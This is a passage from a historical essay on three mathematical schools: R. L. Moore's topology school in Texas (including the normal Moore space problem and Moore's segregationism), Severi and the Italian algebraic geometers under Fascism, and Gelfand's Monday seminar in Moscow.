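According to *The R.L. Moore Papers* (Sorensen, 2004), three of the fifty joined the National Academy of Sciences, three became president of the American Mathematical Society, and five headed the Mathematical Association of America, which focuses more on teaching. Wilder, Gordon Whyburn and R H Bing were the three Academy members and also the three presidents of the Society. The five heads of the Association were Wilder, Bing, Edwin Moise, Gail Young and Richard Anderson.

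All six had their doctorates by 1948. Half of the fifty finished after 1952, when Moore turned seventy, and none of those later students held either presidency or joined the Academy. Moore's age may have contributed, but so may the growth of other American departments, which gave able students more choice. The dissertation topics can't have helped. From 1955 to 1957 four students in a row wrote on spirals in the plane, which interested few people outside the school. Even Bing's dissertation, on simple plane webs, found few readers, and he used to say he still had forty-eight of its fifty reprints.

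The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *R. L. (Robert Lee) Moore*, a page in a database of advisers and students, lists 4,902 academic descendants for Moore. His student Kline has 1,599 of them, and five students together account for about four-fifths, while twenty-two have none.

Several of the best students left Moore's problems for subjects of their own:

| Student | Doctorate | Later field |
|---|---|---|
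| Raymond Wilder | 1923 | Manifolds (spaces that look like ordinary space near each point) and algebraic topology |
| Gordon Whyburn | 1927 | Analytic topology, which studies continuous mappings |
| R H Bing | 1945 | Three-dimensional manifolds |
| Mary Ellen Rudin | 1949 | Set-theoretic topology, which applies modern set theory to topological questions |

Wilder had gone to Texas to study actuarial mathematics, and Bing had been a high school teacher and football coach. Rudin and Anderson were once the only two students in a class. Anderson went on to develop infinite-dimensional topology, and in 1971 Rudin constructed a kind of space that the topologist Clifford Dowker had conjectured did not exist. Wilder and Whyburn stayed on friendly terms with Moore after they changed subjects, so a school could branch into new subjects without the hostility that broke up Luzin's circle.

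### Warsaw and Princeton

Moore's third student, Anna Mullikin, was the first to write a dissertation in the framework of the 1916 paper. She proved an important result about connected sets in the plane, but it turned out that Zygmunt Janiszewski had published it years earlier in a Polish journal. Moore acknowledged this in print in 1924.

Janiszewski belonged to a group that Wacław Sierpiński had begun to gather shortly before 1920. Its members had decided to concentrate on one area so that they could support each other, and they chose essentially the same area as Moore without knowing about him. The Americans apparently first heard of them when the first issue of the Polish journal *Fundamenta Mathematicae* arrived in 1920. Stefan Mazurkiewicz in Poland and Heinrich Tietze in Austria also each proved Moore's 1917 theorem on joining points of a continuous curve, and a later paper by Moore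 repeated results that Maurice Fréchet and another mathematician already had.

Mullikin's lost priority is weak evidence against the ban on reading, since a diligent American reader might easily have missed Janiszewski's paper too. The overlaps also count in Moore's favour. Two groups that had never met chose the same questions and proved some of the same theorems, so the questions were not just one teacher's whim. Contact with the Poles gave the Texans expert readers whom Moore had not trained. Moore and Kline soon became the first authors from outside Europe to publish in *Fundamenta*, and in 1930 Whyburn published a joint paper there with Kazimierz Kuratowski.

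The school's distance from Princeton was more serious. Topologists there, led by Solomon Lefschetz, were developing algebraic topology, which attaches numbers and groups to a space (a count of its holes, for example) and uses algebra to tell spaces apart. In an interview that Lewis quotes, Nathan Jacobson and Edward McShane remembered jokes at Princeton about the Texas and Polish schools. Lefschetz compared a topology book confined to the subject of Moore's group with a zoology book confined to the rhinoceros. He also called the group the "concerning school" because of its papers' titles, and twenty-four of the fifty dissertations have titles that begin with "Concerning".

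Another joke was about "cactoids", which Jacobson called a bizarre configuration. They come from a natural question about what happens when one divides a sphere into connected closed pieces that fit together smoothly enough, then shrinks each piece to a point. If no piece cuts the sphere in two, the result is again a sphere. Otherwise it can be several spheres joined together. Shrinking the equator, for example, leaves two spheres touching at a point. Moore proved in 1929 that the result is always a cactoid, roughly an arrangement of spheres and curves joined without forming extra loops. In 1938 his student John Roberts and Norman Steenrod, who became a leading algebraic topologist, extended this work to other surfaces.

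Wilder's later work is the best reply to Lefschetz. Jacobson said Wilder saw how to make the two subjects into one, and called this a great achievement. One of Wilder's starting points was a theorem Moore published in 1918 about plane regions without holes. It gives a test, using only the region itself, for whether a bounded region's boundary is a simple loop. Roughly, any two points of the region that are close together must lie in a small connected part of it. Wilder needed both Moore's ideas and Princeton's to extend this to higher dimensions, where he used algebra to state a similar condition on small loops and closed surfaces.

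Lewis also finds that Moore's strong personality did not produce a school of imitators, at least among his best-known students, who tended to think and act independently. That is a fair defence of Moore's teaching, but Wilder had to learn the algebra elsewhere, and some of Moore's other successful students later said they wished they had learned algebraic methods from the start. The ban on reading probably hindered them more in this area than it hindered Mullikin, because the Princeton work was in English and easy to find.

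### The normal Moore space problem

The school's most famous question was about which spaces are metrizable, meaning that one can define a distance on the space that gives the same topology. A Moore space has a sequence of finer and finer coverings by open sets. For any closed set and any point outside it, at least one of these coverings has no member that both contains the point and intersects the closed set. It must also be possible to put non-overlapping open sets around the point and the closed set. In a metrizable space, discs of radius 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on provide the coverings, so every metrizable space is a Moore space, but some Moore spaces are not metrizable.

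Every metrizable space is also normal, meaning that any two closed sets with no point in common lie inside two open sets with no point in common. In 1937 Moore's student F. Burton Jones asked whether every normal Moore space is metrizable. The known examples suggested that the answer might be yes. Fleissner (1982), in *If all normal Moore spaces are metrizable*, describes an example found by R. W. Heath. Its points are those of a horizontal line and the half-plane above it. Each point above the line is an open set by itself. The neighbourhoods of a point on the line are Vs with their tip at that point and arms at 45 degrees, which can be arbitrarily short.

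In Heath's space the rational points of the line form a closed set, and so do the irrational points. If every irrational point is given a V, a theorem of René Baire guarantees an interval in which Vs taller than some fixed height stand arbitrarily close to every point. Any V on a rational point in that interval, however short, crosses one of these taller Vs. The rational and irrational points therefore cannot be placed in two non-overlapping open sets, so the space is not normal and hence not metrizable. In *The Normal Moore Space Problem*, Nyikos (1978) wondered why tricks for destroying metrizability in a closely related class of spaces always seemed to destroy normality as well.

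Bing proved that a Moore space is metrizable exactly when it is collectionwise normal. A family of closed sets is discrete if every point of the space has a neighbourhood that meets at most one of them. A space is collectionwise normal if the sets of any discrete family, however many there are, can be put inside open sets that do not overlap. Every metrizable space has this property, because one can draw a ball around each point of each set with a radius of half the distance to the other sets, and balls around points of different sets will not overlap. Jones's question then became whether a Moore space must be collectionwise normal if any two disjoint closed sets in it can be put inside open sets that do not overlap.

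The problem involved set theory from the beginning. Jones proved that a normal Moore space is metrizable if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point, but he had to assume that a set of the smallest uncountable size has more subsets than the set of whole numbers has. He wrote that he had tried "for some time without success" to prove this assumption. Set theorists learned in 1963 that it does not follow from the usual axioms, and by 1967 they knew that Jones's conclusion about these spaces does not either. The usual axioms are therefore consistent with the existence of a normal Moore space that is not metrizable.

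Nyikos reached the opposite answer. He took a discrete family of closed sets in a normal Moore space and imagined tossing a coin for each set. For any outcome, normality provides two non-overlapping open sets, one containing every set that landed heads and the other every set that landed tails. Each point in the family has a neighbourhood inside one of these open sets. How small it must be depends on the tosses, but for each point one can choose a size that works with probability more than 7/8. For two points in different sets of the family, the chosen neighbourhoods both work with probability more than 3/4, and the two sets land differently with probability 1/2. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so in some outcome both things happen. The two neighbourhoods then lie in different open sets and do not overlap. The chosen neighbourhoods therefore separate the whole family, and by Bing's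 theorem the topology comes from a distance.

The argument has a gap, because ordinary probability theory does not assign a probability to every set of outcomes. Nyikos filled it by adding an axiom under which every set of outcomes has a probability, for any number of coins. Kenneth Kunen had shown that this axiom is consistent if the existence of a strongly compact cardinal, a kind of very large infinity, is consistent. Nyikos called his paper *A provisional solution to the normal Moore space problem* (1980) because a later proof might not need the large infinity. Fleissner showed that any proof must need some large infinity, because if every normal Moore space is metrizable, then some universe of sets contains a measurable cardinal, another very large infinity that cannot be proved to exist from the usual axioms. Jones's question is therefore independent of those axioms, like Luzin's about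 projective sets, provided that strongly compact cardinals are consistent.

Nyikos thought that the problem owed its unique position mostly to the influence of Moore's school. Had history gone differently, he wrote, topologists might have heard more about a more general question. But the problem was also a good one, because topologists repeatedly tried new methods from set theory on it first. Nobody could have settled this question, the school's best known, with the tools Moore taught. Moore had little interest in the new methods. He regarded the axiom of choice as true and, according to the Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Moore, Robert Lee* (1990), took little interest in its logical status.

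### Students whom Moore refused

After the University of Texas began admitting Black students in 1950, Moore consistently and explicitly refused to have them in his courses. He turned away Vivienne Malone-Mayes, a graduate student in mathematics. He told another Black student, Walker Hunt, that he could take the course but would start with a C and could only go down. Raymond Johnson, later a professor at the University of Maryland, recalled that Moore came to a topology lecture by one of Bing's students and walked out when he saw that the speaker was Black. Sorensen writes that Moore gradually overcame his reluctance to supervise women and Jewish students but remained a segregationist. Because Moore controlled the topology courses, a student he turned away had little chance of learning the subject from anyone else at Texas.

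Black mathematicians entered the lineage anyway, through Kline in Pennsylvania. Dudley Woodard earned his doctorate under Kline in 1928 and William Claytor earned his in 1934, making them the second and third African Americans with doctorates in mathematics. Woodard taught at Howard University in Washington and started its graduate programme in mathematics. In 1933 Kline wrote to Moore that Claytor's thesis was perhaps the best he had ever supervised. Nobody knows whether Moore commented on it. Claytor later worked with Wilder at Michigan, then turned down a chance to study further at Princeton and made his career at Howard. In the mid-1930s Moore included one paper by Woodard and one by Claytor in a list of papers that cited his work.

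### After 1969

The University of Texas normally retired its professors at seventy, but Moore got permission to stay on at half pay and kept teaching a full load of five courses a year. The university made him retire in 1969, when he was 86 and still willing to teach. By then his best students had been running departments and seminars elsewhere for decades, so his school of topology did not depend on who replaced him. Bing returned to Texas in 1973 and chaired the department. The university named a new building after Moore that year and removed his name from it in 2020.

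Moore's teaching method has spread further than his subject, and many mathematicians now use milder versions of it. Lewis counted 253 publications that *Mathematical Reviews* had classified under Moore spaces by 13 December 2002. About 46% were published after 1981 and 22% after 1991, or roughly six a year in the 1980s and five a year afterwards. Lewis concluded that the area was still active though possibly declining, and said that confirming this would take a more careful comparison with other fields. He also noted that the "Moore spaces" category does not cover everything the school worked on.

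Later work supports that last point. In 1990 Rudin and Franklin Tall organised a conference session to find worthy successors to the normal Moore space problem and other classic problems. *New Classic Problems*, by Balogh, Davis and colleagues, is the write-up. Another of the school's questions was which manifolds are metrizable. Rudin solved Wilder's version of it, and Nyikos then asked a new one. In *A Provisional Solution of Nyikos' Manifold Problem*, Tall (2013) announced an answer that again depends on a very large infinity. *Hereditarily normal manifolds of dimension > 1 may all be metrizable* followed in 2016.

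## Severi and the Italian school of algebraic geometry

Francesco Severi (1879–1961) took over a school that others had built. Italian geometers began classifying algebraic surfaces in the early 1890s, and by 1914 they had a classification that mathematicians still use. Severi joined them as a student, proved some of the school's best theorems, and became the most powerful mathematician in Fascist Italy. He also published theorems that turned out to be false, while mathematicians elsewhere rebuilt the subject with stricter methods. It is harder to say how much of the school's decline he caused.

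An algebraic surface is the set of points that satisfy a polynomial equation, such as x² + y² + z² = 1 for a sphere, or several polynomial equations in a space of more dimensions. The Italians allowed complex numbers as coordinates and added points at infinity so that no solutions would be missing.

### Two display cases

Corrado Segre (1863–1924) taught geometry in Turin. Guido Castelnuovo worked with him there early in his career, and Federigo Enriques came after his degree to study further. Severi arrived in Turin to become an engineer. Roth writes in his 1963 obituary, *Francesco Severi*, that Segre's lectures drew Severi to geometry instead. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Severi, Francesco* (2008), he also developed a taste there for synthetic arguments, which reason about figures directly rather than calculating with equations.

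Mathematicians already understood algebraic curves well and could largely classify them by a single whole number, the genus. Surfaces were so much messier that the German geometer Max Noether used to say God had created the curves and the Devil the surfaces. In a passage translated by De Toffoli and Fontanari in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022), Castelnuovo recalled how he and Enriques had studied surfaces. They invented many examples and sorted them into two imaginary display cases, one for regular surfaces, where the main properties of curves carried over, and one for irregular surfaces, where exceptions of all kinds appeared. They guessed properties that ought to hold for both kinds, with suitable changes, then built new examples to test each guess and looked for a proof only if it survived.

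The genus extends to surfaces in two natural ways. The two versions agree on regular surfaces, and on all others they differ by a number q, called the irregularity.

### Counting by moving the figure

Many of the school's arguments relied on the principle of continuity, which is that the number of solutions to a geometric problem stays the same when the given figures move. For example, to find how many lines meet four given lines in space, one can move the given lines until the first two cross at a point P and the other two at a point Q. The line through P and Q then meets all four. So does the line where the plane of the first pair cuts the plane of the second, and there are no others. Two lines therefore meet all four in this special position, and by the principle the same is true in general position.

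This is quick and correct, but the same style of counting can give a wrong answer. In the nineteenth century Jakob Steiner asked how many conics (ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas) touch five given conics. Touching one conic is a condition of degree 6, so a simple count gives 6⁵ = 7776. The right answer is 3264. The simple count fails because infinitely many straight lines, each counted twice, satisfy all five equations without being actual solutions.

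In 1889 Castelnuovo used a principle of this kind to count certain families of point sets on a curve, and told his readers that it rested more on intuition than on real mathematical reasoning. He thought it acceptable to use an unproved principle on a hard problem as long as one said so. His number was correct, and *Guido Castelnuovo and his heritage* notes that about twenty years later Severi saw how the count might become the basis of a proof. David Hilbert included the justification of such counting methods in his 1900 list of problems, and Roth credits Severi with finding the essentials of a solution in 1912.

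### Severi in Rome

Severi's best work came early. In 1906 he published the theorem of the base, which shows that every surface has a finite list of curves such that some multiple of any curve on the surface is equivalent to a combination of curves on the list. Roth calls this a stroke of genius and reports that nobody else seems to have imagined it might be true. In 1907 Severi shared a prize from the French Academy with Enriques, whose assistant he had been in Bologna.

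About 1922 Severi moved from Padua to the University of Rome, having beaten Enriques to the chair, though Enriques soon got another chair there. Severi became rector in 1923 and signed an anti-Fascist manifesto in 1925, but changed sides after resigning as rector that November. *Francesco Severi* (Ciliberto and Sallent del Colombo, 2018) describes a long memorandum he sent to Mussolini in 1929, suggesting that professors be required to swear loyalty to the regime. The oath was imposed in 1931, and only about a dozen professors refused. Severi joined the new Academy of Italy in 1929, again ahead of Enriques, who was Jewish; the Academy never admitted a Jew. Just before the war Severi founded a national institute for advanced mathematics and personally managed every detail of it. The mathematician Francesco Tricomi later wrote that Severi wanted to be the "padrone" (boss) of Italian mathematics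 and to some extent was.

Beniamino Segre, who had studied under Corrado Segre before working with Severi, drafted a survey of Italian geometry. In a letter of January 1932, Severi told him that it overrated Corrado Segre, Castelnuovo and Enriques and underrated Severi himself, and warned him to weigh his words. Severi added that he was the only living Italian algebraic geometer who had created a school. Giovanni Giambelli, whose approach to counting problems mathematicians now value, never got a university chair, and Ciliberto and Sallent del Colombo think his dispute with Severi was one reason.

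In 1938 Italy's racial laws removed Jews from university posts. Severi wrote to tell his old friend Tullio Levi-Civita that he was replacing him as an editor of the *Annali di Matematica*, and expressed no regret. That December he sat on the committee of the Italian Mathematical Union that approved a statement calling Italian mathematics almost entirely the work of "Aryan" scientists. The committee wanted mathematics to keep the vacant chairs. Severi always denied being anti-Semitic, and Beniamino Segre, who had lost his own chair in Bologna, defended him after the war. But *A Fresh Look at Francesco Severi* (Goodstein and Babbitt 2012) says that the stigma has persisted.

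### Sets of points on a surface

From 1932 Severi worked on a theory of rational equivalence. Roughly, two sets of n points are equivalent if one can be moved to the other through a family of sets indexed by the points of a line. On a curve of genus g, it takes exactly g parameters to specify an equivalence class once n is large enough. In 1934 Severi claimed that on a surface, too, a fixed number of parameters would always be enough, however large n is.

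In the late 1960s David Mumford proved that this is false for any surface with a regular 2-form. A 2-form assigns a signed area to every tiny parallelogram on the surface, and it is regular if it never becomes infinite. Every smooth surface of degree 4 or more in ordinary space has a regular 2-form.

Specifying n points on a surface takes 2n numbers. When the points move, the 2-form gives an area at each of them, and Severi himself had shown in 1933 that these areas add up to zero whenever the points move within one class. But by linear algebra, this total can vanish on at most n dimensions at a time, except at a few special sets of points. Movement within a class therefore has at most n dimensions, so telling the classes apart takes at least n numbers. Since n can be as large as we like, no fixed quantity of numbers is enough.

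A year before Severi made his claim, he already had the tool that would refute it. Mumford acknowledged that the method of disproof was entirely Severi's, and remarked that for once the Italians' technique had been better than their "vaunted intuition".

The rest of the theory had a different problem, which was that nobody was sure what the definition was. At the international congress in Amsterdam in 1954, Pierre Samuel attacked it so effectively, with André Weil looking on, that Severi could not finish his talk. A clear definition came the next year, after Severi had corresponded with the Dutch algebraist Bartel van der Waerden. Roth says that practically nothing could be done with the theory as it stood, though Severi often asked his pupils to find uses for it. William Fulton, who later wrote the standard modern book on the subject, was kinder. He thought that anyone who ignored Severi's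 papers because of their errors and gaps would have to ignore most later papers on rational equivalence too.

### Fifty-two nodes

A node is a point where a surface looks like the tip of a double cone, as x² + y² = z² does at the origin. In 1946 Severi published an upper limit on the number of nodes a surface of a given degree can have. For surfaces of degree 6, the limit was 52.

Counting coefficients makes this plausible. The equation of a surface of degree 5 has 56 coefficients. The four partial derivatives of a sextic's equation (in the four coordinates that geometers use to include points at infinity) have degree 5 and are all zero at every node, so at least four independent surfaces of degree 5 pass through all the nodes. If each node imposed an independent condition on the 56 coefficients, a sextic could have at most 56 − 4 = 52 nodes. The same calculation gives 16 for degree 4, which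 was the known maximum, and 31 for degree 5, where Eugenio Togliatti had found a surface with 31 nodes in 1940.

But the conditions need not be separate. Severi's former student Beniamino Segre refuted Severi's claim with counterexamples that Beauville (2021), in *Nodal surfaces and Gauss genus theory*, dates to 1947. A paper that Segre published in 1952 contains a sextic with 63 nodes. A common account, which *Barth Sextic* repeats, instead credits the refutation to Wolf Barth's 1994 sextic, which has 65 nodes.

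Segre started from a cubic surface (degree 3) with four nodes, chose four planes as coordinate planes, and replaced each of the four coordinates by its square, which doubled the degree to 6. Each point of the cubic off the planes corresponds to eight points of the new surface, so the four nodes become 32. Where a plane touches the cubic, the cubic looks like u = x² + y², with u the height above the plane. Replacing u with v² gives the cone v² = x² + y², so the new surface has a node at each of the four points that correspond to the point of contact. Segre's planes touched the cubic at six points, which added 24 nodes. Seven more came from the edges and corners of the tetrahedron formed by the planes, for a total of 63. In *Constructing sextic surfaces with a given number d of nodes* (1982), Catanese and Ceresa placed the planes differently and got 64, the most this method allows.

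David Jaffe and Daniel Ruberman proved in 1997 that Barth's 65 nodes are the maximum for a surface of degree 6. Severi's limit of 31 for degree 5 was right, but Beauville (2022), in *Even sets of nodes and Gauss genus theory*, calls his proof insufficient. Beauville had given a valid proof in 1979, using ideas from error-correcting codes. *Varieties of Nodal surfaces, coding theory and Discriminants of cubic hypersurfaces* (Catanese, Cho and colleagues, 2022) lists the exact maximum only up to degree 6.

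### The completeness theorem

Severi and Enriques quarrelled longest over the completeness theorem, which both knew to be true. The theorem concerns a curve C that moves on a surface in as large a continuous family as possible. Each neighbouring curve in the family meets C in a set of points, and these sets approach a limit as the neighbour closes in on C. According to the theorem, if C is sufficiently general, the limits make up a whole equivalence class of point sets on C. It follows that the irregularity q measures how many extra ways curves can move on the surface. In 1905 Castelnuovo and Severi both used the theorem to show that several definitions of irregularity agree.

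Severi told Enriques about these limits in 1904. Enriques soon gave a proof of the theorem, Severi gave another, and mathematicians accepted both. Henri Poincaré gave a third proof, using analysis, in 1910. In 1921 Severi noticed that his and Enriques's geometric proofs were inconclusive.

Enriques had found curves infinitely near to C that met it in all the right sets of points, but his argument had a gap because he had not shown that C could actually move towards them. Similarly, if ε is so small that we may ignore its square, then x = ε appears to solve x² = 0, but the only actual solution is x = 0.

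Severi's criticism in 1921 was polite. Enriques answered in 1936 with a new argument, which he called fully rigorous. In one part of it he repeated an infinitely small step to get a longer movement, which assumes that infinitely near curves can be added like ordinary ones. Beniamino Segre apparently objected to another part, and Severi replied in 1941–42. According to Ciliberto and Sallent del Colombo, the tone became very bitter and Severi's replies added errors. Meanwhile Enriques had attacked Severi's analysis textbook as too rigorous, and Severi had attacked Enriques's lectures on geometry as not rigorous enough.

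In *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, Mumford (2011) translated the 1936 paper and tried to repair it. He credits Enriques with a nearly complete proof. The repeated step works if one can divide by every whole number, as one can with complex numbers. The theorem itself is false in number systems that don't allow this. Enriques could not have known this, because nobody had yet developed the geometry of those systems or precisely defined an infinitely near curve. Mumford is much harder on Severi. Ciliberto and Sallent del Colombo suspect this is partly because Mumford's teacher, Oscar Zariski, was close to Enriques and disliked Severi.

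The quarrel lasted so long partly because the school had no agreed way to settle it. Poincaré's proof had established the theorem, so there could be no counterexample. The only question was whether a particular argument counted as a proof, and without a definition each man could appeal only to what he saw. R. L. Moore had at least as much control over his students in Texas, but they could check a proof on the blackboard against his axioms. Castelnuovo, who edited Enriques's last book, published posthumously in 1949, wrote that the argument had many gaps but might be a starting point for others.

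### Rebuilding the subject elsewhere

Van der Waerden, who had learned abstract algebra in Göttingen from Emmy Noether, Max Noether's daughter, was one of three mathematicians who did most of the early rebuilding. He replaced the Italians' "general point" of a surface with a generic point, whose coordinates satisfy only those equations that hold at every point of the surface. One can then pass to a particular point by substitution and calculate algebraically how many times to count each solution. This method replaced the principle of continuity, which had required geometers to imagine a moving figure.

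Zariski had trained in Rome under Castelnuovo and left for the United States in 1927. While writing a book on the Italian theory of surfaces, he became dissatisfied with its proofs and spent the following years rebuilding them with algebra. In 1951, for example, he proved to modern standards a lemma of Enriques and Severi that the 1936 argument needed. Weil wanted to do geometry over number systems with finitely many elements, where pictures are little help, and published his own foundations in 1946. Alexander Grothendieck later recast the subject, and this work finally gave a purely algebraic proof of the completeness theorem.

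Mathematicians also used the new methods to prove some of Severi's guesses. In 1909 he had conjectured a formula for the genus in any number of dimensions, on what Roth calls extremely slender evidence. Kunihiko Kodaira proved it in 1954, using almost every analytic and topological method then available. Severi compared the older methods to an old army rifle and the new ones to the atomic bomb.

### A different kind of rigour

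De Toffoli and Fontanari dispute the usual account that the Italians were simply careless. Enriques distinguished small-scale logic, which checks each step, from large-scale logic, which shows how a whole theory fits together, and he thought teachers paid too much attention to the small scale. Severi similarly contrasted formal rigour with "substantial" rigour, meaning faithfulness to the geometric facts. These distinctions have some merit, since experts often find a good outline more convincing than pages of detail, which can hide a mistake in the overall plan.

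Intuition is hard to share. Fabio Conforto, a student of Enriques, once told him on a walk that he could not see the truth of a statement they had both failed to prove. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and replied that Conforto might as well say he couldn't see the dog. They put the statement in their book anyway, and Conforto later thought it perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof. De Toffoli and Fontanari concede that a community cannot check its work this way, and blame the school's short life on this.

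Their defence works better for Enriques than for Severi. Enriques's intuitions were nearly always right, so one can argue that he was faithful to the facts even when his proofs were incomplete. Severi's limit of 52 nodes was wrong, so it lacked substantial rigour as well as formal rigour.

### Why the school declined

The Italian school's standards of proof were already loose before Severi gained power. Castelnuovo was using unproved principles in 1889, and mathematicians generally accepted the faulty proofs of the completeness theorem when Severi was 25 and just starting his career. Enriques, whom Severi never controlled, was still leaving gaps in his proofs in 1936. But these standards did not force anyone to publish false theorems, since Castelnuovo worked under them too and carefully stated his assumptions.

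Severi's work became less reliable around the First World War. Ciliberto and Sallent del Colombo place the change in the appendices to a 1921 book, which contain many incorrect statements. One famous claim there, that irreducible plane curves with a given degree and number of nodes form a single family, was true, but its proof was incomplete. They attribute the change to his growing self-confidence. Roth adds that Severi was too busy. He was at various times president of a bank, head of an engineering faculty and manager of his own farm. As a young man he had prepared his manuscripts with great care, but later he dictated a few pages when he felt like it, sometimes by telephone.

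Severi's dominance probably did more to prolong errors than to cause them. Young Italian geometers had good reasons not to tell him he was wrong, and several spent their time on a theory with few uses. Beniamino Segre did publish counterexamples within about a year of the claim about nodes, but he had spent most of the previous decade in Britain and was hardly typical.

The racial laws and the war removed some of the people best able to correct the errors of the early 1930s, and cut Italy off while Zariski and Weil were rebuilding much of the field, but they came too late to explain the errors themselves. Severi's distance from the new methods was partly his own choice. He had predicted that the future of mathematics lay in topology and functional analysis, and gave a pioneering course on topology in the late 1920s, but he never rebuilt his own geometry with such tools.

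After the war Castelnuovo removed Severi from the Accademia dei Lincei, the national academy, but soon let him back in. In 1950 the government made Severi president of his institute for life. He kept publishing until he could no longer remember his own earlier results. In the preface to a 1957 book he came close to admitting that the era of classical Italian geometry was over.

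## Gelfand's seminar at Moscow University, 1943 to 1989

Israel Gelfand (1913–2009) started a seminar at Moscow State University in 1943 and ran it on Monday evenings for more than forty years. It came to cover most of mathematics, and anyone who could get into the building could attend. Gelfand would interrupt a senior professor to ask whether a high school student in the second row had understood. In *Creative Discomfort*, Gerovitch (2016) studies participants' memoirs and finds both admiration and outrage, sometimes from the same person.

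Gelfand never finished school. A technical school expelled him because the authorities classed his father, who ran a mill with one assistant, as a capitalist. He moved to Moscow in 1930, where he worked as a library doorkeeper and taught evening classes in mathematics. In 1932 Andrei Kolmogorov, who had trained in Luzin's school, took him on as a graduate student. After the war Gelfand worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which brought him a department at the Institute of Applied Mathematics and, in 1953, election to the Academy of Sciences as a corresponding member. Administrative rules kept him off the university's regular faculty, so he ran the seminar as an adjunct lecturer.

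### Barriers and ways round them

In 1968 nearly 100 mathematicians, including Gelfand, signed a letter protesting the confinement of the logician and dissident Aleksandr Esenin-Volpin in a psychiatric hospital. The authorities replaced the heads of the university's mathematics faculty with Party loyalists and barred the signers from foreign travel. According to Lando (2015), in *Mathematical Education in Universities in the Soviet Union and Modern Russia*, the leading universities also stopped accepting strong students whom they suspected of having Jewish roots. Alexander Beilinson, later a leading figure in algebraic geometry, failed the entrance exams in this period. He went to a teachers' institute instead and transferred to the university in 1977.

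Gerovitch argues in *Parallel Worlds* (2013) that Soviet mathematics thrived because mathematicians built a second set of institutions alongside the official ones. They ran after-school study circles, specialised schools and free evening courses for students the universities had turned away. They also found jobs for one another in applied institutes. The open seminars brought these people together with the official faculty.

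Gelfand's correspondence school for teenagers opened in 1964 and grew from 6,000 to 16,000 students in five years. In 1967 he founded a journal, *Functional Analysis and Its Applications*. When Alexandre Kirillov, the youngest member of its board, doubted that a paper fitted the subject, Gelfand asked whether it was good and said that a good article always fits. Diana Crane complained that a journal under a teacher's control can help a school avoid referees, but Gelfand's also published authors whom other journals rejected because they were Jewish or dissidents.

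Gelfand also used his connections to get Jewish mathematicians jobs in biology laboratories, which had no desks for them. In *The Kitchen and the Dacha* (2024), Gerovitch describes how they worked in flats and rented summer cottages instead. Gelfand sometimes had four co-authors in his own flat at once, three in the rooms and one in the kitchen. He worked with one for about half an hour, left him exhausted and moved on to the next, making three rounds in a night.

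These arrangements make the school's lineage hard to trace. Kirillov (2023), in *Israel M. Gelfand*, credits Gelfand with 26 doctoral students, about half of R. L. Moore's total, but official records often named the wrong teacher. Kirillov was Andrei Zelevinsky's official adviser, although Joseph Bernstein did the actual advising, unpaid. Vladimir Drinfeld, who later won a Fields Medal, was officially a student of Yuri Manin, but he learned the theory of automorphic forms from Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro, whom the university had dismissed.

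### A Monday evening

Outsiders had to get past the guards at the university's main building. Some flashed a similar-looking pass from another institute, some climbed the fence, and those who were fit ran up the stairs, because guards rarely chased anyone to the fourteenth floor. The seminar room had fewer than 150 seats, although some people remember audiences of 200 or 300. Kirillov, who attended from 1957 until the seminar ended, estimates the average audience at about fifty.

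People began to gather at about six. Memoirs disagree about the official starting time, since nothing happened until Gelfand arrived, sometimes two hours late. While they waited, people walked up and down the corridor in pairs, talking mathematics and exchanging books. Some worked at institutes of earth science or industrial building, so this was a rare chance to meet other mathematicians. Simon Gindikin, a regular, once described the delay as part of the scenario. But in Beilinson (2015), *I.M. Gelfand and His Seminar*, Gindikin says Gelfand was "pathologically disorganized" and could not have been punctual if he had tried.

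Gelfand opened sessions with anecdotes and mathematical news. He often replaced the speaker he had announced the week before because he had since heard of something newer. He interrupted most speakers within a few sentences. One speaker timed himself and found that he had spoken for ten minutes of a two-hour session and Gelfand for the rest.

Gelfand checked the audience's understanding through a "trial listener", often a gifted high school student. He would stop the speaker and ask the listener whether the last point was clear. A listener who said yes might have to explain it at the board, and one who stayed quiet for too long might have to repeat the whole talk so far. If the point was still unclear, Gelfand called somebody else to the board or went up himself to explain what the speaker should have said. Kirillov recalls that these explanations sometimes astonished everyone, including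 the speaker.

An unfinished talk continued the next week. According to Beilinson, it restarted from the beginning each time and covered about half of the previous week's material, while a student Gelfand had chosen gradually replaced the speaker. The evening ended when a cleaner wanted to lock the floor. Students then followed Gelfand home, waiting their turn to discuss their work, and the last of them missed the underground and had to walk back across Moscow.

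### Professed incomprehension

Gelfand was famous for asking speakers to explain basic definitions and facts that everyone present thought they knew. He would keep asking until the speaker was thoroughly frustrated, then say something that made the subject clear. One collaborator told an interviewer that people who explained things to Gelfand gradually realised they had not understood those things themselves.

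This worked as teaching because it forced people to decide which parts of an argument mattered. A speaker who has to satisfy a schoolchild must decide which definitions the result needs. Listeners who may have to repeat the argument cannot memorise all of it, so they look for the one step that makes the rest follow. Gerovitch reports that participants learned to look for the simplest example of a phenomenon and the most suitable language for stating a problem. Much of the ignorance was feigned. When Gelfand once asked Manin whether he might put a stupid question, Manin replied that he didn't think Gelfand was capable of it.

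Kirillov remembers a talk by Gelfand's collaborator Mark Naimark that depended on whether a certain integral converges, meaning it has a finite value. Gelfand asked whether the integral was invariant, that is, unchanged by the symmetries of the problem. Naimark said it was. "Then, it converges," said Gelfand, and he would not agree that this needed proof. Gelfand had picked out the essential fact, but he gave the audience no reason for it, much as Enriques gave Conforto none when he pointed at the dog. Unlike Conforto, Kirillov could work out the reason for himself, and he later saw that convergence did follow from general principles.

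### What the seminar did for mathematics

The seminar began with functional analysis, which studies spaces of functions in the way that geometry studies spaces of points. One of Gelfand's early theorems shows how he connected subjects. The continuous functions on an interval that includes its endpoints can be added and multiplied, so they form an algebra. The functions that are zero at a given point form a maximal ideal, which means that adding two of them, or multiplying one by any function in the algebra, gives another function in the set, and that no larger set except the whole algebra has both properties. Every maximal ideal of this algebra comes from a point, so the algebra alone is enough to recover the interval. Gelfand extended this result to a much wider class of algebras. He started with an abstract commutative algebra that satisfies a few rules about size and conjugation, took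 its maximal ideals as points, and proved that the algebra consists of all the continuous functions on the resulting space.

By the 1960s the seminar covered algebraic geometry and representation theory (the study of symmetry through matrices and their infinite-dimensional counterparts), among many other subjects. Gelfand invited students to talks well above their level. He compared learning mathematics to catching a moving tram, which requires running a little ahead of the door.

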